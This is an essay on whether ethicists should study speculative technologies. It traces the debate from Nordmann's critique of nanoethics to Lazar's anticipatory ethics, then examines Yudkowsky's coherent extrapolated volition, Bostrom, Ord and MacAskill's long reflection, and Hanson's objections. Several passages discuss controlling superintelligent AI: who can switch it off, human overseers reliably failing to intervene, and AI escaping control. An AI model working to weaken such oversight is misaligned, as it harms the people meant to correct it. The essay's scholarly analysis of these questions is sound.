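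Nordmann thought the reversal test put the burden of proof on the wrong people. People who want action against global warming have to produce evidence that the threat is real, but the test requires people who decline to prepare for an unknown future to show that they are not biased. He compared this reasoning to that of creationists who claim equal standing because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution.

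The comparison is unfair to the reversal test. Bostrom and Ord were asking whether greater intelligence would be good, and a person can apply their test without believing that anyone will ever invent a way to increase it. Nordmann treated a burden of proof about value as if it were about likelihood. Another of Bostrom's 2006 papers was about likelihood and would have been a better target. In it, Bostrom wrote that assuming AI to be impossible or thousands of years away seemed at least as unwarranted as the opposite assumption. He thought any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rested on a big assumption that could well be false.

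Nordmann read this as an inference from "we cannot be certain" to "the chances are equal", and he called the prospect "something that remains incredible". Bostrom had claimed less. If neither assumption is safe, it is reasonable to give some thought to both possibilities, whatever their exact odds. How much thought they deserve depends on what else needs thinking about.

Nordmann's best-known argument was that ethical concern is a scarce resource which people should not waste on "incredible futures". He named some developments he thought they were overlooking, all of which ethicists could study without a forecast. Doctors were already using deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes relieve tremors and severe depression and can also change a patient's mood. Engineers were filling rooms and shops with radio tags and sensors that might steer people's decisions. Chemists were making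 new materials, and he thought few technical developments of the twentieth century had mattered more than plastics.

He also thought that talk of enhanced humanity was, strictly speaking, unintelligible. People cannot picture themselves as something other than what they are, so they imagine one trait at a time, such as a longer life or a faster mind. Nobody knows whether humanity would be better off if far more people resembled Gandhi. This argument is harder to assess than the others, but the complaint about scarce attention does not depend on it.

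### A different question

Nordmann wanted ethicists to stop asking what the future will bring, because he thought they had no adequate standard for judging a distant future. In his view, human nature can't be the standard because it has never been fixed, and today's way of life can't be because it will be irrelevant to people who no longer live it. He also thought it paternalistic to impose present tastes on later generations, but saw accepting whatever they choose as giving up on ethics.

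He proposed another question: "why should we now accept this or that promise of a technological future?" People can answer it based on their present needs and problems. Suppose a public agency receives a proposal for research on implants that will one day let people share thoughts. The agency has to know how credible the promise is, which recognised problem it would solve, and what else the money could buy. An ethicist advising the agency can give useful answers before the next funding round, without having to decide whether sharing thoughts would be good.

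Nordmann used global warming to show that he had no objection to long-range thinking as such. "If current trends continue, the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades" resembles the sentences he attacked, but he wrote that publics and politicians first took care to convince themselves that the trend was real. The projection assumed only the natural consequences of what people were already doing, not a scientific breakthrough or new technical powers. Once people accepted it, they asked how to slow or stop the trend, and he remarked that nobody was calling for an ethics of life in a world under water.

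The contrast is a good argument for checking the "if", which climate scientists did and many writers on enhancement did not. It is a weaker argument against preparation. Once people have good reason to think the sea will rise, it makes sense to plan for higher water and to consider the moral question of who should have to move. So a forecast that passes the check can justify early ethical work, even on Nordmann's terms.

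### Displacement without deferral

Vinge and Kurzweil might be suspected of thinking that political questions could wait. The ethicists whom Nordmann criticised instead wanted to settle questions about nanotechnology decades early. He charged them with letting an imagined future displace present concerns. He made the same charge against people who wrote at length against enhancement, because they too had accepted that future as their subject.

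Nordmann could not quote anyone advising people to wait, so he had to show that deep-brain stimulation got less scrutiny than it deserved, and that it would have got more if philosophers had not been writing about immortality. He showed at length that the speculative writing was bad and gave examples of neglected topics, but he did not measure the neglect or offer evidence of what caused it.

Nordmann's remedy also defers some questions. He spoke well of ethicists who exercise "the virtue of patience" and enter a debate only when a particular issue arises, as the toxicity of nanoparticles eventually did. For questions about enhancement, this means waiting until somebody can enhance people. The reason for waiting is that too little is known yet, but this leads to Collingridge's dilemma, because by then companies may have built products and gathered customers. Nordmann's question about present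 promises partly addresses this, since it would bring research programmes under scrutiny early. It would help less with a technology that arrives by accident or comes from work that promised something else.

In *Against nanoethics*, the physicist Richard Jones summarised a talk he heard Nordmann give at a meeting on human enhancement near Edinburgh. On Jones's account, early ethical attention also closes debate, because it lends credence to futures that nobody has tested, and the resulting impression of inevitability "shuts off the possibility that we can steer" technology. Well-meaning ethicists would then produce the same passivity that critics attribute to Kurzweil, though Jones reported no evidence that audiences react this way. Jones also passed on practical suggestions, including that a committee of historians and statisticians assess Kurzweil's thesis about exponential growth.

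### Roache: unlikely is not the same as unimportant

Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008, in the journal that had published him. She focused on his argument that ethical concern is scarce and set aside his claim that talk of enhanced people was unintelligible, which she thought could not by itself support a case against speculation. She did not dispute that ethicists have limited time, but she rejected the idea that they should ration it by how speculative a topic is.

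Her first objection was that a ban on speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance. Researchers choose between projects before anyone knows what they will yield, so advice that guides the choice must concern something that does not yet exist and may never exist.

She argued too that such a ban would rule out some of the most important ethical projects. Some futures are unlikely only because nobody has tried to bring them about, and reformers who could discuss only what was already probable could never argue for anything new. Nordmann might have replied that a reformer starts from a present wrong, which is where he wanted ethics to start. That reply would allow campaigns against existing injustices, but it leaves less room for asking which new things would be worth having.

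Her most influential point was that, in cost-benefit analysis, a severe enough outcome can deserve preparation even if it is highly unlikely, because the importance of preparing depends on the outcome's probability multiplied by its harm. Roache used this against John Weckert and James Moor, who had defended a precautionary principle for nanotechnology that counts only "credible" threats. Precautionary principles are meant to be more cautious than cost-benefit analysis, but this one would exclude some dangers that cost-benefit analysis includes.

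An invented example shows how Roache's reasoning works and where it can fail. Suppose a familiar harm has a 50 per cent chance of happening and would cause 100 units of harm, so the expected loss is 50. A speculative disaster has a 1 per cent chance and would cause 20,000 units, so the expected loss is 200. If a year of study could remove a tenth of either loss, it would prevent 5 units of the familiar harm or 20 of the disaster, and the ethicist should study the disaster. But so little may be known about the disaster that a year of study would remove only a hundredth of the loss, or 2 units, in which case the familiar harm comes first. The familiar harm also comes first if study could remove a tenth of either loss but the disaster's true probability is 0.01 per cent. Roache is right that low probability does not settle the matter, but her method depends on estimates that become less reliable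 as the topic becomes more speculative.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) has since applied the same principle to AI in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. He states it as a rule of safety that holds from aviation to zoo-keeping: "the more disastrous a potential failure, the more improbable it needs to be" before people can safely ignore it. He thinks even well-qualified commentators on AI have overlooked it. The rule is a reason to think about disasters, but it gives much less support to debates about who should have a right to memory implants, and a good part of the writing that annoyed Nordmann was of that kind.

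Roache concluded that speculation was a red herring, and that ethicists, scientists and everyone else should concentrate on maximising what is most valuable, whether it lies in the present or the future. Nordmann could accept most of this and still believe that the valuable work was on deep-brain stimulation. They disagreed about how to proceed when nobody can say how probable a future is. Nordmann would set such a future aside until somebody produced evidence, whereas Roache thought that enough might be at stake to justify examining it.

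*Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* offers another defense of speculation. It draws on the history of environmental ethics to argue that speculative thinking lets people notice values, reframe issues and raise questions that would otherwise go unasked. If so, speculation can also widen a debate about the present.

### The cost of looking ahead

In 2009 Nordmann returned to the subject with Rip in the journal Nature Nanotechnology. By then the editors of a book on nanoethics had argued, much as Roache did, that advanced nanotechnology might be remote but would be so disruptive that scenarios about it deserved attention. They suggested that it would be better to worry about something irrelevant than to be unprepared.

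Nordmann and Rip answered that this ignored the relevant work ethicists could have done in the time they spent on irrelevant worries. They then tried to show that the loss was large. Writers on brain implants discussed the privacy of thoughts that machines could read, but they passed over the brain's plasticity. Brain functions have no simple fixed location, and a brain adapts to an implant, so nobody could predict how the two would perform together. The imagined devices also required advances in linguistics and cognitive psychology, where progress tends to be much slower than in sensors. Meanwhile, Nordmann and Rip wrote, nanoethicists mostly overlooked that deep-brain stimulation can alter personalities. In medicine, ethicists paid relatively little attention to remote monitoring, which was likely to change relations between patients, doctors and hospitals.

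The examples are plausible, but "mostly overlooked" is still an impression, because Nordmann and Rip did not divide their count of publications in the field by subject. They also did not ask whether medical ethicists outside the field were already studying deep-brain stimulation, which would make its absence from nanoethics matter less. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* repeats the complaint about the ethics of brain science and improves it by distinguishing moral theory from applied ethics. Far-fetched cases can be legitimate in moral theory if the principles are supposed to hold even in extreme circumstances. They are harder to justify in applied ethics, and they do harm if they divert attention from urgent problems.

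Nordmann and Rip's two recommendations were better supported than their diagnosis. They wanted ethicists, scientists and journalists to discuss the quality of promises, since hardly anyone had an incentive to check a prediction or hold its maker to account. They also wanted ethicists to examine particular nanotechnologies instead of writing about nanotechnology in general, because a new antibacterial surface and a new drug raise different problems. They thought scientists would benefit too, since worry about the most futuristic visions could raise doubts about all ongoing work.

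Others took up the first recommendation, and by the early 2010s the dispute was largely about how to look ahead. In *Assessing Expectations*, Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011) accepted that ethicists should not take promises at face value, and set out to build a "toolbox" for judging how plausible those promises are. Brey (2012) distinguished between stages of research. While scientists are still studying basic techniques, they may not know what devices will result, and reflection on the consequences may be wholly speculative. Ethicists have more evidence once engineers are designing a product.

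### Exploration without advice

Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, thought the criticism was too serious to leave unanswered. If Nordmann and Rip were right, large parts of nanoethics were misguided, so the field had to either refute them or change direction. As a sign of how widely their view was shared, he noted that a European project on the ethics of nanotechnology had adopted the slogan "Move away from speculative debate!"

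Grunwald partly agreed with each side. He argued that all ethics of technology relies on uncertain knowledge about consequences, so speculation is legitimate if writers make clear what sort of knowledge they are relying on. But he thought reflection on the most speculative possibilities could never be applied ethics. He called it explorative philosophy and assigned it to the study of meaning, human nature and knowledge.

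In practice this limits what an ethicist may conclude. A philosopher who imagines people without ageing might learn something about why a finite life matters to us, or about what people want when they say they want to live for ever, but should not then tell a health ministry how to spend next year's budget. Nordmann had already allowed for inquiry of this kind, which includes Descartes's thought experiment about an evil demon who deceives us about everything. In Nordmann's view, philosophers take such stories seriously enough to learn from them, but not to believe them.

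Grunwald's proposal is attractive, but it does not answer Roache's argument about severe dangers. Even a speculative, remote catastrophe can give a government a reason to spend money now. If nobody may base practical advice on speculation, governments will hear about such dangers only after they have become probable.

Nordmann later extended his criticism to anticipation in general, including exercises in which scientists and citizens discuss possible futures to guide research. He argued that such exercises can give people an illusion of control over the future and make them worse at seeing what is going on around them. Urueña replies that Nordmann defined anticipation too narrowly, as using knowledge of what may come to prepare for it. Some exercises try to predict and others try to plan, but people can also use scenarios to explore alternatives, or to analyze an existing promise and ask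 who finds it plausible and desirable. That last use is close to what Nordmann recommended in 2007.

### Lazar's technological horizon

The philosopher Seth Lazar extended the dispute to AI in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He defends "anticipatory ethics", which tries to identify a technology's problems early enough to change its design. He thinks it is especially worthwhile when progress is rapid, discoveries may reach the whole of society quickly, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people can influence those outcomes beforehand.

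The most contentious of these is how fast discoveries spread. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, argue that inventions usually take a long time to become products, which would leave more room to wait and see. Lazar answers that AI arrives as software. The companies that own or fund the leading research also run the systems every sector depends on, and an update can reach billions of people. By 2010, he notes, a new method for predicting which ads people would click could go from a research conference to 700 million Facebook users within months.

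The condition about levers separates AI from nanotechnology. An ethicist could advise on whether scientists should pursue a nanotechnology, but could do little to shape it. AI developers decide how a system behaves when they design and train it, and their expectations about its effects on society influence those decisions. Even correct foresight is of little use to people who cannot act on it, and here Lazar explains better than Nordmann did why so much nanoethics came to nothing.

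Lazar's example of success is the work on discriminatory algorithms. Researchers warned that careless use of machine learning would disadvantage minorities, and the harm so far has been smaller than their writings might have suggested. Lazar credits the warnings, because developers corrected several of the systems that researchers had exposed. His argument depends on those corrections, since the harm would also have been modest if the warnings had been exaggerated. The corrections are good evidence that exposing flaws in existing systems helps, but Nordmann would have welcomed that work too. The researchers who found that facial analysis programs were less accurate for some groups, for example, were testing products already on sale.

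Lazar limits anticipation to what he calls the technological horizon, the possible worlds that people can reasonably understand from what they now know about AI and about present social, political and economic structures. Ethicists need both kinds of knowledge to keep speculation in check. Few rules constrain what they can say about purely hypothetical machines, and if society may also have changed beyond recognition, they have to invent the society as well.

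Inside the horizon, Lazar asks ethicists to take a capability that an extension of today's systems might acquire, place it in existing institutions, and look for hazards and opportunities, rather than predict how everything will turn out. AI agents, for example, can carry out long tasks without supervision, and they will enter an economy in which a few platform companies already have great power over their users. Lazar infers that agents will tend to concentrate that power further. Designers and regulators can act against this hazard, and he denies that the tendency makes any particular outcome inevitable.

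He thinks this method also answers the moral objections, and writes that conditional projections "cannot plausibly contribute to AI hype". This is too quick, because Nordmann's complaint was that conditionals do not stay conditional. A journalist or minister can turn a careful paper about what would follow if agents could do most office work into a statement that they soon will. Careful authors are not to blame for that, but they cannot prevent it by wording their own claims conditionally.

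Lazar's answer to the charge of distraction is stronger. He argues that one cause may help another as easily as harm it, and also that future risks might be morally more serious than present ones. A critic who dismisses those risks in advance assumes the answer to the question anticipatory ethics is meant to investigate. He adds that those who look ahead can study more than extinction. If they neglect the other ways AI could damage society, he writes, extinction might come as "a blessed relief" to the survivors.

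### Transformative AI and the horizon

It is less clear that the method can handle transformative AI, which Lazar defines as AI that rapidly changes nearly every sector of society and has capabilities whose outlines and effects are hard to foresee. He reasonably compares forecasting a world of unlimited scientific progress to predicting what will happen after a genie has granted infinite wishes. Such speculation rarely leads to a definite course of action, and better evidence may make it unnecessary.

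He is optimistic partly because of timing. He argues that there is a non-trivial chance somebody will build transformative AI within a decade. If that happens, its design will probably resemble that of existing systems, much as DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, resembles OpenAI's much earlier GPT-2. The large structures of society will probably still be recognisable, and the builders will most likely be today's leading companies, which people can already influence. Ethicists therefore know enough to prepare something like standard operating procedures, which others can adapt when transformative AI arrives.

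Lazar's reasoning holds only if transformative AI arrives soon. If it takes forty years, or comes from a design that nobody has thought of, present knowledge may help little. Lazar accepts this, and says that people who expect unfamiliar machines or an unfamiliar world should regard the project as neither feasible nor urgent. Companies and governments may also be less stable than he suggests, because AI that is not yet transformative could change them first. Still, contrary to a common intuition, his argument implies that the sooner a forecaster expects the transition, the more present knowledge applies to it, and the weaker the excuse that nobody can yet think about it usefully.

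Lazar describes several ways to do the work, of increasing ambition. The most cautious is to criticise a company's picture of the future on its own terms, for instance by asking a laboratory that promises safe superintelligence how the public would control it. A bolder approach is to look for assumptions that AI may undermine. In most political theories, people are roughly equal in ability and depend on one another, and an artificial person that could copy or merge itself would not fit this description. The most ambitious approach is to construct a political theory for the new world, and Lazar wants philosophers who attempt this to explain how society would get there as well as what it would look like.

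### After the "if" comes true

Nordmann considered human-level AI within fifty years to be one of several incredible futures. Twenty years into that period, machines have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and some researchers believe AGI already exists. Bostrom's modest claim that it would be rash to picture 2050 without human-level AI looks much better than Nordmann's dismissal of it.

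It is harder to say whether ethicists in 2007 should have spent more time on the subject. Nobody had built a large language model, so nobody could test one or change how it was trained. Ethicists therefore lacked the means of influence that Lazar's standard requires. They could clarify concepts, as Grunwald later described, and persuade others to take the possibility seriously. That work may have been very valuable, but Nordmann could reasonably have thought that most ethicists had better uses for their time.

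Nordmann's own tests now favour studying advanced AI. He wrote that one sign of a reasonable extrapolation is that it underpins research someone is currently funding, and companies now raise enormous sums on the promise of AGI. Advanced AI has also come to resemble global warming as he described it, in that outsiders can measure the trend and people can influence its causes. He accepted preparing for rising seas, and an ethicist who prepares today for more capable AI systems is doing the same kind of work.

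Nordmann's warning about dropped conditionals has, if anything, become more useful, because when one forecast comes true, the others made alongside it seem more credible. That machines can prove theorems does not mean that they will soon do most jobs reliably, that goods will then be cheap, or that the owners will share the gains. A politician who starts preparing for abundance has assumed all three. In 2007 Nordmann mocked the proposal that criminal codes should hold machines responsible for what they do. Now that AI agents act for their users, responsibility has become a practical matter, though the pressing question is the more modest one of whether the user, the developer or the firm that deployed the agent pays for the damage.

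The question he proposed in place of forecasts has lasted best, because it never depended on the forecasts being false. If a company offers superintelligence and a cure for every disease, people can still ask why they should accept the offer on these terms and from this owner. The terms matter more as the offer becomes more credible. Lazar's most cautious method amounts to putting this question to the AI laboratories.

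It has become harder to prove that forecasting a Singularity displaces today's political questions. In 2007 a critic could call time spent on thinking machines a waste, whatever it displaced, because the machines were imaginary. In 2026 the risk of AI systems escaping human control deserves a committee session. Anyone who objects that such a session never reached the tax on automation has to show that the tax would otherwise have been on the agenda and that it mattered more.

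## Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Ord: leaving moral philosophy to wiser successors

Nordmann could not quote anybody who advised waiting, but a critic can quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who each proposed in print to leave certain moral questions to later and better minds. They also thought surviving the transition came first, so their case for waiting combines two of the usual reasons.

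### Coherent extrapolated volition

Engineers who know how to give a superintelligence an aim still have to choose one. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a Singularity Institute paper, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the machine do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

In his simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and he wrongly guesses box A. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to take box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. If Fred is actually acting from hatred, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified at himself once the hatred faded, then his volition does not include the murder.

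The machine would make this sort of estimate for everyone alive. It would model how people would change after learning more, thinking longer and arguing with one another, and then look for wishes on which the results agree. The strong, clear preference of a tenth of humanity could outweigh the weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent, so a simple majority would not be enough. The machine would need far more agreement to push people towards something than to stop them from destroying it. An 80 per cent chance that our distant descendants will treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand, is a poor reason to fill people's lives with it but probably a good reason to stop anyone wiping it out. The machine would leave options open where the future depended on decisions humanity had not yet made.

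Within two days Yudkowsky had partly changed his mind. He now thought that such rules for weighing wishes belonged to one possible way of living after the Singularity, and that the first machine should mainly find out what humanity would want to replace it with. This might be another AI, a legislature or a constitution.

He preferred this to writing down values because he thought any list would be incomplete. People have hundreds of drives, and a machine that received ten of them would ignore the rest, so it might keep everyone safe by taking away their liberty. A list would also preserve the mistakes of its period. Yudkowsky pointed out that people still alive could remember black passengers having to ride at the back of the bus, and wondered which present customs would look as bad later. His candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. *Coherent Extrapolated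 Volition* (Tarleton, 2010), a later paper on the same proposal, also argued that building in any particular moral theory would raise serious philosophical and ethical difficulties.

Yudkowsky also denied that programmers had any right to choose for everyone. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were competent, cautious and sincerely afraid of ruining the future. An outsider would advise them not to trust their present convictions and to consult the whole world as well as their fellow believers. He concluded that he should take the same advice. He therefore refused even to include a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong.

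This leaves a good deal for the programmers to decide. Yudkowsky counted the wishes of all living people and let their extrapolated majority decide whether to admit chimpanzees later. He chose a collective process over granting each person's own wish because he thought a collective process could later hand power to individuals, while the individual version could never be undone. The programmers would also choose how far to extrapolate. They might appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome. Until the machine was finally set going, the programmers could switch it off but not steer it. He allowed them about three attempts, because a team that tried sixteen versions until it liked the result would be choosing the outcome itself.

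Yudkowsky required anyone who wanted to argue on his mailing list about what the machine would decide to donate to the institute. A $10 donation bought 48 hours of argument, and $1,000 bought the right to argue until the Singularity. He thought people enjoyed moral argument so much that it would keep them from the technical work on which survival depended. This was a literal attempt to close a debate, but only on one mailing list, and he let people report problems with the proposal for free.

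### Philosophy with a deadline

Bostrom made a more modest proposal in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quotes most of the passage in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* (2014). Bostrom begins by measuring a discovery's worth by what the world gains from having it sooner. If a mathematician proves a theorem in 2030 that somebody else would have proved in 2060, the world has it thirty years earlier, which is worth little if nobody uses it in those years.

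Bostrom argued that philosophers could leave some of the "eternal questions" to their "hopefully more competent successors" and work meanwhile on making sure that such successors exist. He reasoned that a superintelligence, or even people with moderately enhanced minds, would answer fundamental questions better than today's philosophers. In a footnote, he said he wanted some of the best minds to consider moving to problems where an earlier answer makes a difference, but denied that everybody should give up pure mathematics or philosophy.

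*Superintelligence 29*, the final session of an online reading group on the book, lists the work Bostrom thought could not wait. Besides technical work on safety, he wanted people to look for considerations that could reverse their view of what to do, and to build a network of capable people and donors who could respond to them. This work affects the transition, so it would be no use afterwards.

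Häggström found the proposal wise and balanced, but noticed that it has an odd consequence when two teams prove the same result at once, as happened when two teams announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. By Bostrom's reckoning, each proof was worthless because the other team already had the result, yet the world might have waited years if neither team had found a proof. A commenter on the post raised the more practical difficulty that nobody can tell when a result will be needed. A theorem of Fermat's was known for centuries before it became useful in encryption.

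Bostrom's advice has worked well for mathematics. Someone who decided in 2014 to leave the Riemann hypothesis to more capable successors had to wait only twelve years, until Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude in November 2026. But a computer can check a proof line by line, and nobody can check in that way whether equality matters for its own sake. If a superintelligence gave an answer that most people found repellent, they might be unable to tell whether it understood the question better than they did or had made a mistake.

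The proposal also depends on knowing which problems are urgent. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, put off work that Bostrom thought could not wait. Ng compared preventing AI from turning evil to working on overpopulation on Mars, and said he did neither because both problems were too far off for anyone to do anything productive about them. One member of the reading group found this fairly reasonable for technical work, but pointed out that people would notice if Mars became crowded and might not notice when safety research became possible. Even if Ng and Bostrom had agreed about how to value a discovery, they could have sorted the problems differently, because they disagreed about when the machines would arrive.

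### The long reflection

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made postponement part of a long-term plan for humanity. In *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in *What is existential security?*, he recommends three phases. Humanity should first reach "existential security", where the risk of extinction or permanent ruin is low and stays low. It should then hold a "long reflection" on what is worth pursuing, and only afterwards start working to achieve its potential.

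The philosopher William MacAskill, who had described the idea in interviews before Ord's book appeared, imagined ten billion people debating for ten thousand years. Ord suggested "centuries (or more)", and MacAskill has also suggested perhaps a million years. MacAskill argued that such a delay would be short if humanity may last for billions of years. He pointed out that Aristotle was brilliant and took ethics very seriously, yet defended slavery. Present-day thinkers, he argued, have probably made mistakes as bad, and would spread them across the galaxy if they started settling it now.

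MacAskill wants people to do the moral reflection themselves, whereas in Yudkowsky's scheme a machine predicts what they would think after long reflection. He told the podcaster Lucas Perry in 2018 that it would be reckless to order obedient AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. The systems could supply arguments, but people should judge them, or at least hand over judgement only gradually. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he remained more interested in how a society reaches its values than in fixing what they should be. A review in *Prospect* described his response to the danger that one set of values becomes permanent as a search for "meta-values", such as reason, empathy and a willingness to let opinions compete.

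The long reflection leaves large decisions to people today, who have to reduce the risks, decide who takes part, and prevent anyone from making an irreversible choice, such as settling other star systems, before the others have finished thinking. Ord did not want to postpone this work. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he called for new institutions to manage existential risk and suggested seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords for representatives of future generations. He also thought a more mature humanity would put as much talent into governing new technologies as into developing them.

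### The shared argument

The proposals differ in scale, but a single argument can stand for what they have in common:

1. People today are probably wrong about some important moral questions, and cannot tell which.
2. Later people or machines will be better at answering them.
3. Waiting for those answers costs little compared with what is at stake.
4. The choice will still be open when the answers come, and whoever has power will act on them.
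5. So people should now secure the arrival of those wiser minds and keep the choice open, and leave the answers to them.

The first premise is hard to deny, but the third is much easier to attack because its truth depends on who is waiting. If caging chimpanzees is a crime, as Yudkowsky thought later generations might conclude, then the chimpanzees spend each year of waiting in a cage. A defender can answer that preventing extinction matters more. That may be true, but it is an argument about priority, and it would justify postponing the question even if the delay did enormous harm.

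Felix Stocker attacks the second premise in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. He doubts that moral philosophy resembles a long calculation that more people could finish sooner. Following Isaiah Berlin, he suggests that there may be several good ways to live that exclude one another, as Athenian political freedom and Spartan discipline did. If so, no amount of thought will reveal the best one. He also draws the opposite lesson from the example of Aristotle. If Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, the philosophers of the long reflection might be just as loyal to whatever had made their own society possible.

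The proposals allow for a lack of agreement, though they offer less without it. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent, in which case his machine would report failure instead of inventing an answer. MacAskill has suggested a compromise in which different parts of civilisation pursue different ideals. But dividing the universe among rival ideals is a political settlement, and if people will have to bargain eventually, they may reasonably ask why they should not start now.

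### The choice of a procedure

Yudkowsky wanted to avoid deciding for humanity, but he conceded that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". This matters because different procedures would produce different winners. He discussed the possibility, which his scheme did not rule out, that 80 per cent of humanity would be selfish even after extrapolation and vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. When a correspondent, Christian Rovner, said that such coercion made him uneasy, Yudkowsky replied that either humanity or the programmers would have the power to decide. He said that the Last Judge could reject the outcome, but that programmers who excluded it in advance would be taking over the world.

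That leaves out how people ordinarily protect minorities. Citizens elect an assembly, the assembly writes a bill of rights, and later citizens can amend it, usually with difficulty. The rights don't come from a few engineers or from a prediction of what everybody would think after fifty years of growing up. Yudkowsky's scheme takes every living person into account without letting anyone vote. He did expect direct voting to take over once people's decisions matched their deeper wishes, but the machine would judge when they did.

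Who controls the machine is just as political a question. In a review of *Superintelligence*, Brundage highlights Bostrom's argument that one AI project might get far enough ahead to achieve its goals globally. If so, the people running that project would choose whether to consult humanity at all, and a plan to leave ethics to wiser successors would depend on their keeping to it. People would have to settle who owns the system, who can inspect it and who can switch it off before the system worked.

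### Safe machines and self-rule

Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, a former White House adviser, had already set out in detail how people could lose self-government to machines that behaved exactly as intended. *AGI and Democracy* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024) argues that a system that outperforms most people at every intellectual task will probably also be better at writing, applying and enforcing rules. Clubs, schools, employers and government agencies will therefore want to use it. Once it carries out tasks better than officials do, they will be tempted to let it choose the tasks, and then to let it set priorities for society. People could hand over power gradually and for sensible reasons, without any machine having to seize it.

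Controls on the machine would not be enough to prevent this. Lazar and Pascal conclude from decades of research on automation that people assigned to supervise an automatic system and step in at critical moments reliably fail to do so. A control protects democracy only if human institutions can use it and are expected to.

Lazar and Pascal distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. When a company invites the public to comment on how its AI should behave, the company still decides which questions to ask and what to do with the replies, and investors who have put in tens of billions will have more influence than the commenters. So they want the public to decide whether anybody should build AGI at all. If the public says yes, Lazar and Pascal would add strong oversight and a well-funded public laboratory with no duty to make a profit.

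This is a serious problem for coherent extrapolated volition because it applies even if the machine predicts everyone's wishes perfectly. Suppose a town must choose between a hospital and a school, and a machine correctly predicts that after a year of discussion the residents would choose the hospital. If it builds the hospital at once, the residents get what they would have wanted, but they have not governed themselves. They haven't heard one another's reasons or had to persuade anyone, and if they dislike the hospital, they have no decision of their own to reverse.

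Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection. He hoped the machine would give humanity "emergency first aid", set a few background rules that people could understand, and otherwise leave them to run their own lives. He could add that if people deeply want to govern themselves, a machine that follows their deeper wishes will let them. But a right to self-government that lasts only as long as a machine predicts that people want it is weaker than one they can enforce against the machine. His scheme would fully answer the objection only if the machine gave up its power permanently, which the scheme permits but does not guarantee.

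The long reflection does better on this point, since people would do their own arguing. But they would still need to control the agenda, and after several thousand years of using AI research assistants, it might be hard to tell whether they did.

Lazar and Pascal are less convincing when they call it "self-evidently undemocratic" for companies to pursue AGI without permission. Democracies let companies develop most technologies without a vote, and they do not say how disruptive a technology must be before that changes. Their example of successful restraint is human cloning, which offers a country little military or commercial advantage, whereas Vinge's argument that competition defeats every ban was about technologies that offer a lot. These problems weaken their demand for a vote on AGI more than their warning about gradual surrender, which gives people a reason to act early. Lazar has since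 argued, in an essay on AI agents, that the urgent task is to rebuild democratic institutions now, because no one can depend on the agents to uphold them.

### Making everyone wait

In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) objected to holding civilisation still while people deliberate, which he thinks would be dangerous even if no machine took part. In the excerpts reproduced in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that people make countless small choices that reinforce one another, and that within a few decades these add up to changes that could be reversed only at enormous cost. Nobody decided all at once to build cities around the car, for instance. To prevent such changes for centuries, an authority would have to supervise far more than weapons and pathogens, and Hanson thought it would deserve to be called a "world government". People raised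 under it might come to see a static world as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going for ever.

Defenders replied that a long reflection could permit ordinary change, even when it is hard to reverse, and prohibit only what nobody could undo even in principle. Another participant doubted that this distinction would work, because with enough money and coordination people could reverse almost anything short of extinction. Others argued that Hanson's alternative was worse. His book *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by copies of human minds, and several readers thought such a future would destroy most of what people value. Hanson answered that it contained a great deal he valued, and that he preferred even an unconstrained version of it to an eternal long reflection. So the dispute is partly about values, which is awkward for a proposal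 meant to let people with different values cooperate while they work out who is right.

Stocker adds that humanity is supposed to become safe before making its great choices, but becoming safe may require making some of them. Removing the risk of nuclear war might take a world government or a single dominant power. Persuading people to hold back for ten thousand years might require much longer lives, so that those who made the sacrifice would live to see the result. These are the kinds of change that the reflection is meant to examine. A group that expects a huge reward for reaching the stars first also has reason to leave early, and the more likely it is that someone will leave, the less anyone else gains by staying.

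Stocker considers whether fast computers could shorten the reflection to a few days, which would remove most of the temptation. But building the computers would take years, and people could make irreversible mistakes during that time. Another possibility is to give defenders a technological advantage, which Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* lists alongside world government and strong global coordination as a way for humanity to choose its future deliberately. If that advantage were large enough, a group that raced ahead could not impose its choice on the rest, and there would be less need for a world police force.

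Hanson does not object to waiting itself. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was too early to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and could use the resources for other things meanwhile. A researcher can put off a question without stopping anyone else from acting, but a long reflection works only if everybody waits, which makes it a question of power. Hanson's objection is very strong against ten thousand years of near-stillness, but weaker against a treaty on a handful of acts, such as sending out self-copying spacecraft, which governments could supervise without controlling daily life.

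### Philosophy can wait longer than law

Bostrom's way of valuing discoveries is a good test of whether to postpone legislation along with ethics. If a philosopher asks whether inequality is bad in itself or only because of what it does to the poor, an answer in 2060 may be nearly as good as one today. But a clerk who loses her job to software in March needs to know what she will live on in April, and an answer in 2060 is worth nothing to her. By this test, we should postpone the abstract question but deal with the practical one now.

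Legislators can act without a finished moral theory. One member of a parliament may support an unemployment benefit bill out of compassion, another because she thinks workers have earned the benefit, and a third because he fears riots. They can pass the bill together without ever resolving their disagreement. If the law works badly, a later parliament can amend it.

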